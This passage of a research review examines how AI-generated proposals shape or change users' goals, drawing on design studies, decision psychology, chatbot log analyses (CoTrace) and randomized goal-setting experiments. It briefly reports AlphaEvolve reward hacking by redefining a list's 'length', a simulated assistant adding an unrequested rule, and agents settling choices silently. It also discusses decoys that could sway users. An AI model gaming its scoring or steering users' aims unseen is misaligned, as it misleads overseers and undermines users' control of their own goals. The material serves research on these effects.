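Maher and Poon implemented the idea with genetic algorithms, programs that keep a population of candidate designs, score each with a "fitness function" and combine the best ones to make the next generation. A standard genetic algorithm scores every generation by the same function, so the goal stays fixed. Maher and Poon let the function change too, either by making it part of each candidate or by evolving a second population of fitness functions alongside the designs.

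A program that is allowed to change both its designs and the standard used to judge them can succeed simply by adopting a standard that its current designs already meet. Something outside this process has to prevent that. People need an outside check too, because a user who keeps revising the brief to fit the latest picture will always end up with a match.

For *Creativity in the design process* (2001), Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross studied nine experienced industrial designers who thought aloud while designing a litter system for Dutch trains. The designers developed part of a solution, used it to reconsider the problem, and moved back and forth until the two fitted, rather than settling the problem first. For example, learning that much of the litter was newspapers suggested collecting them separately, so the brief came to cover paper as well as bins.

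The leaflet user would be doing the same if, after seeing a dozen designs, they decided that neighbours already like the shop but keep walking past it, and asked for a street sign instead. If this explanation is right, the user's next message will describe a different problem, and some old requirements, such as the size of the page, will no longer apply.

Nine experts who invent their own solutions are weak evidence about people who receive finished ones from a machine, though researchers have since reported similar behaviour with generative AI. Developers of earlier generative design software assumed users would behave this way. *V-Dream* (Keshavarzi, Bidgoli and Kellner, 2020) describes a virtual-reality tool for sorting through more than 16,000 computer-generated monitor stands. Its developers built it as a cycle because they believed users tend to redefine objectives they couldn't state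 well at the outset, but they didn't measure whether this happens. They say users want to "calibrate the solver", but someone who rewrites an objective to get better output from a program may still want the same monitor stand as before.

### Preferences formed while choosing

Each explanation so far gives the person a reason to change, but preferences can also change without one. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews evidence that people often work out a preference only when asked for it, and that their answer depends on how they are asked. In the best-known case, people consider two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer bet but demand a higher price to sell the riskier one, so which bet they seem to prefer depends on whether they are asked to choose or to set a price.

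One explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when naming a price and on the chance of winning when choosing. Kanwal and Tran list related findings, including Kahneman and Tversky's demonstration that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people about a preference influences it. An AI system could therefore estimate a user's goal differently depending on whether it asks the user to pick one of two images or to give a score out of ten.

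People's preferences also depend on which other options they see. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people two Minolta cameras, priced at about $170 and $240, and the choices split evenly. When another group could also choose a model at about $470, 22% took the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among those in the second group who chose one of the original two cameras, 72% took the $240 one, compared with 50% in the first group. This is the compromise effect, in which more people choose an option when it falls between two extremes.

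In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto had students choose between two options for products such as cars, restaurants and beers. They then added a third option that was worse than one of the original two in every respect, but not worse than the other in every respect. Hardly anyone has a reason to choose this third option, called a decoy, but adding it raised the share of students who chose the option that beat it. This contradicts most theories of rational choice, under which adding an option can make people less likely to choose an existing one, but not more likely.

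People who believe preferences are stable can reasonably argue that the shopper in the camera example learned something from the $470 model. A shopper may not know how good a camera they need, and may take the range in the shop as a clue to what other people buy. This argument is weaker for decoys, because an inferior product gives little information about which of the other two is better.

It isn't clear how far the decoy effect extends to images. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect when they described options with numbers, but mostly didn't when they showed people pictures or had them taste the products. A user who compares subscription plans in a chatbot's table may be more affected by it than one who compares pictures of cafés.

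### Two explanations for the same switch

Learning about quality could have led the leaflet user to switch from A to B. Suppose they start with equal weights and print a test copy of A, but the photograph comes out muddy. They realise that a shop selling itself on comfort can't hand out a shabby leaflet, and $w$ rises to 0.7. B now scores 7.1 and A scores 6.2.

Now suppose they print nothing and the system shows a third design, C, which scores 7 for quality and 4 for cheapness. B beats C on both, while A beats it only on cheapness, so C is a decoy for B. C comes last with equal weights (5.5) and with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 (6.1), so anyone who simply added up the scores would ignore it. But B is clearly better than C, and two of the three designs on the screen are now high-quality. If that draws enough attention to quality to move $w$ to 0.7, the user ends up with the same totals as the one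 who ran the test print. B could win even if the weights stay equal, because A leads by only half a point and the user may give B more credit than that for being plainly better than C.

Both users ask for B, and both may say that quality matters more than they thought, so telling them apart requires a different question.

| Follow-up | User who learned about quality | User swayed by the decoy |
|---|---|---|
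| Remove C and offer A and B again | B | A |
| Replace C with a poor copy of A (quality 4, cheapness 8) | B | A |
| Offer a new pair without a decoy: (4, 8) or (7, 4) | The better one, 6.1 to 5.2 | The cheaper one, 6.0 to 5.5 |

The predictions for the second user assume that the decoy's influence ends when it leaves the screen, but it may last longer. Someone who chose B and gave quality as the reason may keep caring about quality, and will then pass every test in the table. This person learned nothing about leaflets, and a decoy placed next to A would have given them the opposite goal just as easily, though one could still say that their new goal is like any other.

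### Staying close to the example

Examples can also narrow what people think of. David Jansson and Steven Smith named this "design fixation" in 1991, defining it as a "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer produces. In their experiments, student designers worked alone on problems such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Some received a picture of an existing solution along with the brief, and their designs shared more features with it than the other students' designs did. The students who saw an example also copied its faults. The coffee cup instructions ruled out straws and mouthpieces, but the example had both, and students who had seen it were more likely to include them.

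The coffee cup example is the most relevant to goals. Those designers broke a written rule against straws, presumably without deciding that straws were acceptable. This form of fixation affects the ideas people come up with but does not change the standard they judge them by. If someone had pointed at the straw and read out the brief, the designers would probably have called it a mistake.

Later experiments gave mixed results. One replication that used designers from the same discipline and the same picture as the original found clear fixation, but researchers disagree about whether common or unusual examples cause more of it. Examples can also help people produce ideas as well as hinder them. There is some evidence that teaching designers about fixation reduces it. Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave three of Jansson and Smith's problems to 12 teams of master's students, and the teams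 that first learned about fixation copied fewer elements of the examples than the control teams ($p = 0.025$). With so few teams, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Fixated and satisfied users both ask for small variations on what is already on the screen. If the system produced an image quite unlike the earlier ones, a satisfied user would reject it, but a fixated user might be surprised to prefer it. Researchers have begun to run fixation experiments with AI-generated images.

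A copied feature can later become part of the goal. The leaflet user may leave a chalkboard in the picture only because the first image had one, then complain when it disappears five versions later.

### Coming to like what one has chosen

That complaint may also arise because people tend to value things more once they have picked them. Jack Brehm published the founding experiment on this effect in 1956. Women rated a set of household products, chose one of two to take home, and then rated everything again. Their ratings of the chosen product rose and their ratings of the rejected one fell, especially when they had first rated the two similarly. Brehm explained this by cognitive dissonance: people feel uncomfortable about having given up something good, so they change their opinions to match their choice.

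This would mean that when an AI system offers four images and asks which is best, each choice slightly changes what the user wants. A user who picks the café over the tea house, perhaps with only a slight preference, would like cafés more and tea houses less in the next round. They would then ask for small changes to the café, defend it against alternatives and be reluctant to go back. A series of nearly arbitrary choices could produce a firm preference.

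In 2010, M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that Brehm's design can produce the same pattern when nobody's preferences change, because ratings are imprecise and choices give further information about what people like. Suppose a user's true liking is 7 for the café and 5 for the tea house, but each rating is off by a point or so at random, and they happen to rate both at 6. They will usually choose the café, because they do like it more. On average, their next ratings will be 7 and 5, so the gap will grow from 0 to 2 even though their taste hasn't changed.

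Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate every option twice before choosing. Ratings of the options these people later chose had already risen between the first round and the second. The choice can't have caused that rise, so at least part of the classic result was an artefact of measurement.

In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled later experiments designed to remove the artefact and still found that choosing changes preferences. Kanwal and Tran read the later literature as showing that this happens mostly when the initial preference is weak or uncertain. Many users of generative systems start that way, such as those who had no view about tea houses until the system proposed one. People sometimes even defend a choice they never made, an effect called choice blindness.

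Anyone who studies goal change in chat logs faces the same statistical problem, because the image a user picks may be better evidence of what they originally wanted than their first request was.

### Goal change in library searches

In *User redefinition of search goals through interaction with an information retrieval system* (2004), Philip Hider tried to measure how often people's goals change in response to what a system displays. His assistants interviewed people at a public library in Singapore before and after they used the catalogue. In 38 of 102 usable sessions (37%), the person changed what they were looking for in some way.

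People's goals changed in 42% of the 81 searches for a subject rather than a particular book or author. In 19 of the 81 (23%), the person could point to something on the screen that had prompted the change, nearly always a title in the list of results. Most of the others whose goals changed either said the idea had just come to them or had changed course after a first search failed. Hider puts the true rate between 23% and 42%, and suspects that a few people had merely described their goal badly in the first interview.

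He then studied the logs of FirstSearch, a service that gave libraries access to many databases through one interface. Logs don't record what people want, so he coded how each query differed from the one before. He counted adding a subject term, or replacing one with a related term, as a likely change of goal, but not adding a date or a language, since people often do that just to shorten the list of results. By this measure, about 26% of searches in WorldCat, a catalogue mainly of books, included a likely change of goal that the person followed up with another query.

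The rate depended on the database. Averaging over the middle half of searches, Hider counted 0.03 such changes per search in WorldCat, 0.27 in other databases when people downloaded no full articles, and 0.81 when they did. People who download articles may be more persistent searchers, which would explain part of the gap between the last two figures. The published version, *Search goal redefinition through user‐system interaction* (Hider, 2007), lists abstracts and clickable subject terms among the features that contribute to changes of goal. The evidence on abstracts is mixed. One comparison of databases with and without them showed a clear difference, but across ten databases the correlation was modest (0.37) and not statistically significant.

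Hider found no link between the number of search results and the number of changes people made. If people had reworded their queries mainly because the first search failed, short lists of results should have led to more rewording. This indirectly supports the idea that people were responding to what they read, though the samples were small.

The analysis assumes that people reword queries for purely tactical reasons about equally often in every database. In *Constructing an index of search goal redefinition through transaction log analysis* (2007), Hider calls logs a relatively indirect way to examine users' intentions. In his library study, for example, he had both a screen recording and the person's own account for 11 sessions, but the two agreed in only five sessions on whether the goal had changed. Some people typed in a new topic but said their goal was the same, while others said it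 had changed but typed nothing new. One of the latter had searched for microcontroller technology and realised on seeing the results that the books were too old.

Even when people agree that results changed what they wanted, they may be wrong. One person asked for books on "Visual Basic C++", saw a title that mentioned Visual C++, searched for that and reported that the results had changed what they wanted. Visual Basic and C++ are different programming languages, so this person may have wanted the same book throughout and only learned what it was called.

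## What has been observed when people work with generative systems

Hider had to infer changes in people's goals from library queries a few words long. People tell a chatbot far more about what they want, and they react in writing to what it produces, so conversation logs should be a richer record of how their goals change. Kim and colleagues built a tool called CoTrace to work out from such logs who introduced each requirement and what prompted it. Other researchers have observed or interviewed designers, engineers, mathematicians and people making plans for their own lives.

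### How CoTrace analyses a conversation

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations with commercial chatbots: 293 about writing, 177 about programming, 92 about data analysis and 76 about planning. They selected conversations with sustained collaboration, so the sample leaves out quick questions and probably many people who gave up early. The models they could identify came mostly from the GPT-4 and Gemini 2 families, which are now several generations old.

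In the analysis, one language model splits each message into small actions, such as adding a constraint or supplying a draft, and labels each action as shaping the goal, executing it or neither. A second model groups the actions by the outcome they serve and lists the requirements for each outcome. It lists a requirement only if someone presented it as binding and a reviewer could judge whether the result meets it.

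CoTrace then searches for earlier actions that influenced each requirement. It discards earlier turns whose meaning is too different, and a judge model scores the actions that remain. An action scores 4 or 5 if it deals with the requirement directly, for instance by requesting it, and 1 to 3 if it only supplied context that prompted the requirement. Actions in the turn where the requirement first appeared score 5 automatically. The contribution of speaker $p$ to requirement $r$ in role $\rho$ (shaping or executing) is the sum

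$$M(p, \rho, r) = \sum_{a \in A_p,\ \mathrm{role}(a) = \rho} I(a \to r),$$

where $A_p$ is the set of the speaker's actions and $I(a \to r)$ is the score of action $a$.

Suppose the coffee-shop user sees an image of a glass-and-concrete interior and replies that the chairs must be old armchairs. The reply scores 5, and the image might score 3 for prompting it. But the formula counts producing an image as execution, so the 3 goes to the system's execution total and the user gets all the credit for shaping the requirement. If the image counted as shaping, the system's share would be 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. The main measure of who shapes goals therefore omits much of the influence a proposal has just by being displayed. Kim and colleagues analyse that influence separately.

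Because CoTrace counts only binding requirements, it also misses preferences until the user has become fairly definite about them. The instructions to the judge model exclude conditions introduced with words such as "ideally", "could" or "maybe", which people use while they are still working out what they want. A user who types "maybe something warmer?" therefore adds no requirement to the record.

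### Users set the direction and models add detail

In the four kinds of task, humans did 75–89% of the goal shaping and models did 96–99% of the execution. The full paper's abstract puts the models' share of goal shaping at 11–26%, while Kim and colleagues' abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, puts it at about 10% "at the macro level". The lower figure may cover only broad outcomes, where models contribute least, or it may come from an earlier analysis. The full paper's range is safer to cite.

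Models added more requirements in technical work than in writing or planning. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. Many of these concerned implementation, such as technical constraints, assumptions about the computing environment and checks for correctness, which users rarely specified themselves. For example, a user might ask for a script that sorts photographs, and the model might specify what the script must do with a damaged file. In writing and planning, the models mostly added kinds of requirements that users also introduced.

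CoTrace adds up influence over requirements without weighting them by importance. A requirement that fixes an essay's argument counts the same as one that fixes its length. A model's share of the total could therefore be small even if it supplied the most important idea, or large even if it supplied only unimportant details.

### Requirements that follow a proposal

As the conversations went on, users introduced more and more requirements that the judge model attributed partly to something the assistant had done. One of the researchers classified 30 of these cases by hand according to what the assistant had done. In 18 (60%), the assistant had supplied material and the user had come up with a requirement in response.

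That category includes more than proposals. In 11 of the 18 cases, the user had asked the assistant to refine complete or partial work it had delivered. In six, the assistant had provided background information, and in one it had laid out a plan. Of the other 12 cases, four began with a broad goal or an implied preference, three began with an invitation to continue, and five were unclear. Because the sample is small, 11 out of 30 is compatible with a true share of about 22% to 54%. And because every case in the sample already showed the assistant's influence, neither percentage describes users' requirements in general.

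Kim and colleagues write that users often "realize additional requirements" when they see an artefact. The word "realize" suggests that users already had these requirements, which can't be established from the logs. The judge model's instructions give several possible explanations for an influence, including that the user realised a previously unstated preference or that an implicit intention became explicit, but not that the result gave the user a new preference. A researcher who reads those labels as findings would conclude that proposals reveal goals, because the scheme has no label for cases where proposals create them.

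The published CoTrace analysis also focuses mostly on who introduced requirements, not on how often users abandoned them, although CoTrace can record revisions and deletions. A user who replaces a goal usually has to drop something, as the coffee-shop user drops "modern". CoTrace therefore provides good evidence that people elaborate their goals after seeing proposals, but much less evidence about whether they replace them.

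### Chatbots, agents and simulated users

Kim and colleagues compared the chatbot conversations with logs of people working with AI agents. The table gives the share of requirements that the AI system introduced.

| Task | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33.1% | 5.3% |
| Data analysis | 47.0% | 5.6% |
| Planning | 37.7% | 18.4% |

They conclude that agents take less initiative than chatbots in shaping goals, even though agents act more independently. But the agent and chatbot logs come from different datasets, with different people and models. CoTrace also misses choices that an agent makes without announcing them. If an agent decides that a report needs no charts and writes it without mentioning the decision, CoTrace finds no requirement, although the agent has settled the matter more firmly than a chatbot that says "I'll leave out charts" and waits for an answer.

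To remove the differences between datasets, a simulation had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro play both the user and the assistant in 288 sessions of writing, planning and data analysis. In half of the sessions, the assistant had to send a message before each use of a tool. In the other half, it could act without one. Assistants contributed directly to 42.9% of requirements when they had to write first and to 24.5% when they did not. When messages were optional, assistants typically wrote after using a tool, mostly to report what they had done. The message rule clearly had an effect, but part of that effect may be that assistants announced choices they would otherwise have made silently. These announcements still matter because they give the user a chance to object before the work is done.

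In a second simulation, the researchers changed how the simulated user behaved. The assistant's share of requirements rose from 30.65% to 69.64% when the user was vague, and to 51.47% when the user steered with open questions and invitations to continue. The size of the first effect is uncertain. The overall rise was 39 points, but vagueness raised the share by 31.8 points in the chat setting and 17.8 in the agent setting, an average of about 25. The overall figure must therefore depend on how the researchers pooled the sessions.

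The direction of the effect is unsurprising, because the instructions told the simulated user to treat its preferences as tentative and not to volunteer detailed requirements, which left the assistant to supply them. In one session, the user suggested that two mathematical problems "might be relevant" to a literature review, and the assistant then made it a requirement that the section be a single flowing narrative with no subheadings. A language model told to act uncertain does not reliably show whether a real user would have welcomed that rule, objected to it or never noticed it.

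The number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the output ($-0.002$ on one measure and $-0.011$ on another). The final results met 75.1% of the assistants' requirements and 62.7% of the users', but the assistants carried out 35.3% of their own requirements in the same turn in which they introduced them. Without those cases, the assistants' rate was 61.5%, about the same as the users'. An assistant that states a requirement while already meeting it will always look successful, and the same risk arose with Maher and Poon's programs. The quality measures were also fixed in advance, so they couldn't measure whether a session had led anyone to a better goal.

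### What ten people thought of their own conversations

Kim and colleagues report that seeing CoTrace's analysis of their conversation with a chatbot changed people's ratings of their contributions by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. Ten students each used a chatbot to plan a day out for visiting parents. They rated how much they and the chatbot had contributed, then did so again after seeing the analysis.

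| Contribution rated | Average change | Average size of change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Own share in executing the goal | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chatbot's share in executing the goal | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Own share in shaping the goal | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| Chatbot's share in shaping the goal | −0.4 | 1.6 |

The shift of nearly 2 points concerns execution, as the students decided that they had done less of the work than they first thought. Their ratings of who had shaped the goal also changed, but some rose and others fell, so the averages barely moved. On average, the students gave the chatbot slightly less credit for the goal after seeing the analysis. These ratings do not show that people generally overlook a chatbot's influence on their goals, though they may well do so. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the students may also have adjusted their answers towards the percentages on the screen.

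The students' comments are more informative than the averages. Nine of the ten said that the tool made them notice something new. One agreed with the finished plan but remarked, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Another objected that the tool did not account for the thinking involved in choosing between the chatbot's suggestions. This is a good objection because some of the preference effects found in psychology arise during choosing, and a transcript may show only the choice.

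The task left limited room for goals to change, because the instructions already listed the parents' preferences, including a slow pace, famous landmarks and reliable restaurants. Each student also planned a different trip with another student, and one said that this partner kept checking and clarifying, which "made me revisit my initial goal". A partner's questions, as well as proposals, can lead people to reconsider what they want. Indirect influence made up 25.3% of influential utterances with chatbots and 14.8% with human partners. The human pairs planned for different travellers and could search the web, so the type of partner may not be the only cause of the gap.

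### Changing the problem or steering the tool

The theory that problems and solutions evolve together predicts that a generated design should sometimes change a designer's understanding of the problem. In *Empirical Study of Problem-solution Co-evolution in Human-GAI Collaborative Conceptual Design*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes among 20 novice designers. The designers had 30 minutes each to design a baby seat and a musical toy. Five used ChatGPT 3.5, five used the image generator Midjourney, five used both and five used neither. Afterwards they watched recordings of their sessions and explained what they had been thinking.

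The researchers divided these accounts into 686 segments and labelled each by how it moved between problem and solution. A segment moves from solution to problem when an idea changes or reframes the designer's understanding of the problem, which should be the kind of event that goal change involves. The paper reports how the designers reasoned and how creative the results were, but not how often each group made that move, so we can't tell from it whether designers with AI reframed their problems more than those without.

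The examples also suggest that the label covers several things. In one segment with this label, a designer criticizes the result, saying that the material in an image looks inappropriate and the surface treatment is wrong. In another, a designer complains about operating the tool, saying that the word "chair" influences the image too much and that the prompt gives no way to control this. Neither designer clearly wants a different baby seat from before.

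The difference between groups was largest for abduction, which here means forming a tentative idea or explanation. Designers with no AI tool averaged 10.6 instances each, those with ChatGPT 17.8, and those with Midjourney 37.8. Experts also rated the Midjourney group's designs more creative than the control group's (4.3 against 3.6 out of 7). Guo and colleagues conclude that generative AI can help people explore how to frame a problem. However, they identified abduction partly by words such as "maybe" and "could", which people also use when guessing what a prompt will do. In one segment they coded as abductive, a designer tries the word "feasible" in a prompt without knowing whether it will work. They also acknowledge that explaining a session afterwards may have encouraged abduction.

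A study of gear train design shows more clearly how people can change a request without changing their goal. In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), Ataei, Matejka and colleagues asked ten people with engineering design experience to find the cheapest gear train for a wind turbine that met a set of requirements. Each person used two interfaces to the same generative model, for ten minutes each. In Explore Mode, they entered target values and received a batch of complete designs. In Copilot Mode, they built one design part by part, choosing from the model's suggestions.

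Nobody's first batch in Explore Mode contained a design that met every requirement. Most participants then changed the target values and generated another batch, whereas nobody changed the targets in Copilot Mode. The same people used both modes, in varying order, so differences between participants can't explain this. Ataei and colleagues compare the changes in Explore Mode to the way designers reformulate problems in creative design, and suggest that Copilot Mode may draw attention away from the problem. They also note that building a design part by part took most of the ten minutes, which left little time to try new targets.

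But the turbine's requirements never changed. One participant noticed that the designs kept extending too far in one direction and entered a lower value to compensate. Suppose any length from 90 to 110 is acceptable and the model tends to overshoot by 20. Asking for 100 produces 120, which is too long, while asking for 80 produces 100. The person has requested a length outside the acceptable range but still wants the same gear train. A system that interpreted the request literally would infer that they now wanted a shorter one.

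The participants' comments offer better evidence of unstated goals. One experienced designer had no confidence that the generated gears could transmit enough torque, because the interface gave no load ratings. Another participant worried about stresses in the shaft. The task and the tool covered only speed, position and cost, but these engineers had other standards, which they would presumably have applied to any gear train. Seeing a proposal that didn't address those standards gave the engineers a reason to mention them. The other experienced designer said that next time they would sketch something first, "to figure out what I wanted". Some participants with less expertise accepted the model's top suggestion.

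### Mathematicians and "intentmaking"

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how mathematicians worked with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs and improves them over many generations. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that scores every program the system generates. Over three months, 11 mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments on research problems they chose themselves. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, analysed interviews, messages and records of the experiments.

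The researchers use "intentmaking" to mean discovering, defining and refining the goals of an experiment by interacting with the system. Most of their examples are about describing an existing goal rather than forming a new one. In earlier work with in-house experts, they found that users typically started with a clear mathematical objective, such as fitting as many spheres as possible around a central sphere, but didn't know how to describe it so that AlphaEvolve could make progress on it.

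In one exchange, a mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in many dimensions) as possible. The system had no way to measure whether a failed attempt had come close, so the mathematician and a member of the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges. The mathematician warned that cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting all of them. Partial credit was meant to guide the search while the goal remained cutting every edge, so the evaluation function deliberately differed from the goal.

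AlphaEvolve also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. In one case, it created a new type of list and changed what the list's "length" meant. The user then had to specify that a length must be a real length. This requirement was new to the specification, but the user very likely already wanted it. Such cases fit the idea of a latent goal unusually well, because almost anyone with that problem would reject the trick immediately.

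Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish learning about the mathematical problem from learning about the system, and compare the latter to calibrating a laboratory instrument. The gear-train participants who corrected for overshoot were learning about the system. Both kinds of learning lead to revised requests, and an experiment log may record only the changed score or penalty. Learning about the problem is more likely to change a goal, since a mathematician may discover that a different question is more interesting.

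Some evidence points to change at that higher level. One participant said that starting was so easy that "I just think of something and I think 'well, let's try that'", and another would never have got anywhere without the generated code. The system apparently made questions easier to investigate, which led people to take up some they would otherwise have left alone, as Simon's account of aspiration levels would predict. The content of any particular proposal was not necessarily a cause.

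Some people also started with vague goals on purpose. One mathematician spent little time thinking about what the system should do, expecting it to be easier to "see what it guessed and then try and correct it". If the system supplied most of the requirements in such a session, it would be doing what the user intended. So the share of requirements that come from the system isn't enough to show whether the user has lost control of the goal. It also matters whether the user checks them, as these mathematicians did with quick tests before starting experiments that could run for days.

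AlphaEvolve's developers also influenced the mathematicians. They suggested ways to set up problems in a shared discussion channel, and the interface included an assistant with their advice built in. The study describes how expert users revise specifications when they have a good deal of help, and it doesn't compare them with mathematicians who lacked the system.

### Preferences people add to a plan

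People planning a holiday or a change of career can't test a proposed plan the way mathematicians can often check a program's solution, so the plan might influence their goals more. Wang and Liu (*Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, 2025) interviewed 14 people while they used ChatGPT for plans of this kind, including a weight-loss programme, a trip to Yellowstone and preparation for filmmaking.

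The researchers sorted the 89 prompts by main purpose. The most common was asking for detail or refinement (24 prompts), followed by checking information (15) and giving background (13). Nine prompts revised a plan, and seven stated a preference or constraint. These counts are weak evidence of how often people change plans on their own initiative, because 29 of the 89 prompts came from templates the researchers offered. One template asked ChatGPT to revise part of the plan to suit a preference that the participant would fill in.

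Most of the preferences in the interviews seem to have existed before ChatGPT proposed a plan. The person going to Yellowstone dropped a stop because they disliked long hikes, and pointed out that their flight landed at 10 pm. Someone planning two weeks in Japan found the first plan too general, said they had many preferences, and told ChatGPT to ask about them. ChatGPT had little information about these people because the researchers had provided the accounts and switched off its memory. A generic plan gave participants something to correct, and their corrections mostly supplied missing details about their circumstances and tastes.

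A few comments describe something closer to a new idea. A participant working on a strategy for becoming a health influencer said of ChatGPT's suggestions, "I never would have thought of these". Another, who had asked for help with anxiety, began to think about its causes after ChatGPT asked why they felt anxious. Both comments describe learning something that could change the person's goal, though neither shows that it did. A two-hour session is also too short to show whether people kept to a plan or still wanted the outcome it was meant to achieve.

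### What a transcript leaves out

People don't always say when their goals change. The coffee-shop user may decide that a café would be better, but accept the modern picture because the leaflet is due and end the conversation. Or they may start a new chat with a new request, which would count as a separate task in a log analysis. Interviews can reveal some of these cases, but, as in Hider's library study, people's accounts may not match what they did.

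Analysts who use a language model to label thousands of messages also depend on that model's judgement. One of the CoTrace researchers checked samples of the extracted goals, requirements and influence labels and accepted 92–97% of them, but this check did not cover anything the model missed. Other models divide the conversations differently. Kim and colleagues matched the requirements found by GPT-5.2, their main judge, with those found by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the actions linked to the matched requirements overlapped by 70% on average. With Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the overlap was 28%. Llama also traced 77% of requirements to the assistant's messages, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2.

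Kim and colleagues tested how much such errors matter by adding random mistakes to the labels. Even with mistakes in 30% of the labels, three of their four main findings held in every trial and the fourth held in 86%. This suggests that random errors are not a serious problem, but the test did not cover errors that mostly go one way. Six of the nine mistakes they found in the influence labels named the wrong author. In some of these, the judge model credited the user with requirements that the assistant had derived from a broad request. If most errors go in that direction, the analysis underestimates the assistants' contribution, and adding more logs would not fix the problem.

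A perfect record of what everyone said and thought would still lack a comparison. The effect of showing one set of images rather than another on whether people end up wanting a café is

$$P(\text{café} \mid \text{images A}) - P(\text{café} \mid \text{images B}).$$

Logs from users who saw one set of images show only what those users went on to request, not what similar users would have requested after seeing different images. Suppose 40 of 100 users who see modern interiors later ask for a café. Their logs could be the same whether 38 or only 5 of 100 similar users would have asked for one after seeing bakeries, though the choice of images made almost no difference in the first case and a large difference in the second.

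Comparing users who saw different images doesn't isolate the images' effect on what they chose, because the images depend on what people ask for. Someone who describes the coffee shop as a place to sit all afternoon will get warmer pictures, and was probably more likely to choose a café to begin with. But an image generator can return different pictures for the same prompt, so two people who type identical words may see different things by chance. With enough such pairs, a researcher could estimate the effect of the pictures from logs alone. Few people type identical prompts for the same purpose, though, so it is easier to run an experiment that assigns proposals at random.

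## Experiments on whether AI proposals steer people's aims

When researchers randomly assign which proposals people see, any later difference between the groups is probably an effect of the proposals. Some experiments recorded the goals people wrote down, while others recorded opinions, actions or products such as essays and apps, which are only indirect evidence about goals. For example, someone who turns against standardised testing after using a writing assistant may still want the same things as before from their next essay.

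Many of these researchers report effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

### Which goals people write down

The experiment that comes closest to measuring a change in goals tested an AI career coach. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults, nearly all in Britain or the United States, to one of three groups. Everyone had to set three career goals for the coming month. One group did so without help. Another first answered written questions about their background, priorities and the activities that energised them. The third discussed similar topics for about 22 minutes with "Leon", a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and then worked out their goals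 with it. The analysis covers the 323 people who passed the attention checks and returned two weeks later.

In the chatbot group, 40.3% of the goals were unrelated to work, compared with 13.2% in the group without help and 10.6% in the questionnaire group. The questionnaire covered mostly the same topics as the conversation, so reflection alone doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and a language model classified the goals. Their significance test treats every goal as independent, although each person set three. In the group without help, 24 of the 105 people left no written goals to classify. But even if all 24 had set only non-career goals, such goals would still have made up only about 33% of that group's total. The conversation very probably affected which goals people recorded.

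It is less clear whether Leon affected what people wanted, because the chatbot's instructions differed from those given to people in the other groups. Leon had to help with career goals, but it also had to put the user's own priorities first and follow users who resisted the career framing. People in the other groups were only asked for career goals, and they mostly complied. Someone who cared most about getting fit might have written "update my CV" in one of those groups and "run three times a week" with Leon, without any change in priorities. In that case the chatbot would have revealed a goal the person already had, which is roughly how Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné interpret the result. They can't confirm this because they didn't ask people what they wanted before the conversation.

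They measured self-concordance, which is how far people pursue a goal because they enjoy or value it rather than out of guilt or outside pressure. The three groups scored about the same. Within the chatbot group, the 70 people with at least one non-career goal scored higher than the 37 with only career goals ($d = 0.44$). This fits the idea that the chatbot uncovered goals people already had, but non-career goals may simply be more enjoyable.

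After two weeks, the chatbot group reported more progress than the group without help ($d = 0.33$), but not significantly more than the questionnaire group ($d = 0.08$). These comparisons are hard to interpret when the groups are pursuing different goals, because people can start running within two weeks but can rarely get promoted that quickly. Molinaro and colleagues point out that discovering a more important goal may be a good outcome even if people complete fewer of their goals.

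### Tailored suggestions

Leon asked questions, gave feedback and helped draft goals together, so the trial doesn't show which of these mattered. An earlier experiment by an overlapping team, reported in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Maier and colleagues, 2026), separated them. In it, 543 people in the UK each set a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning Python, and planned when and how to act on it. The team ran this preregistered experiment in December 2024 with a version of GPT-4o, an older model than the publication date suggests.

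The table shows the average scores for the five chatbots. Human coders rated how specific each goal was and whether each plan linked a specific action to a specific occasion.

| Chatbot | Goal specificity (0–4) | Quality of plan (0–4) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed messages | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Fixed step-by-step guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
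| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| Guidance, suggestions and feedback | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Suggestions were three examples at each step, based on what the person had already said. Feedback consisted of questions about missing details, such as a deadline, without examples. Adding feedback to the guidance made goals clearly more specific, while adding suggestions made no difference. Suggestions may have made plans slightly worse. The researchers had predicted an improvement and tested only for that, but a two-sided test of the same result ($z = -2.28$) would give $p \approx 0.02$ before correction for multiple tests.

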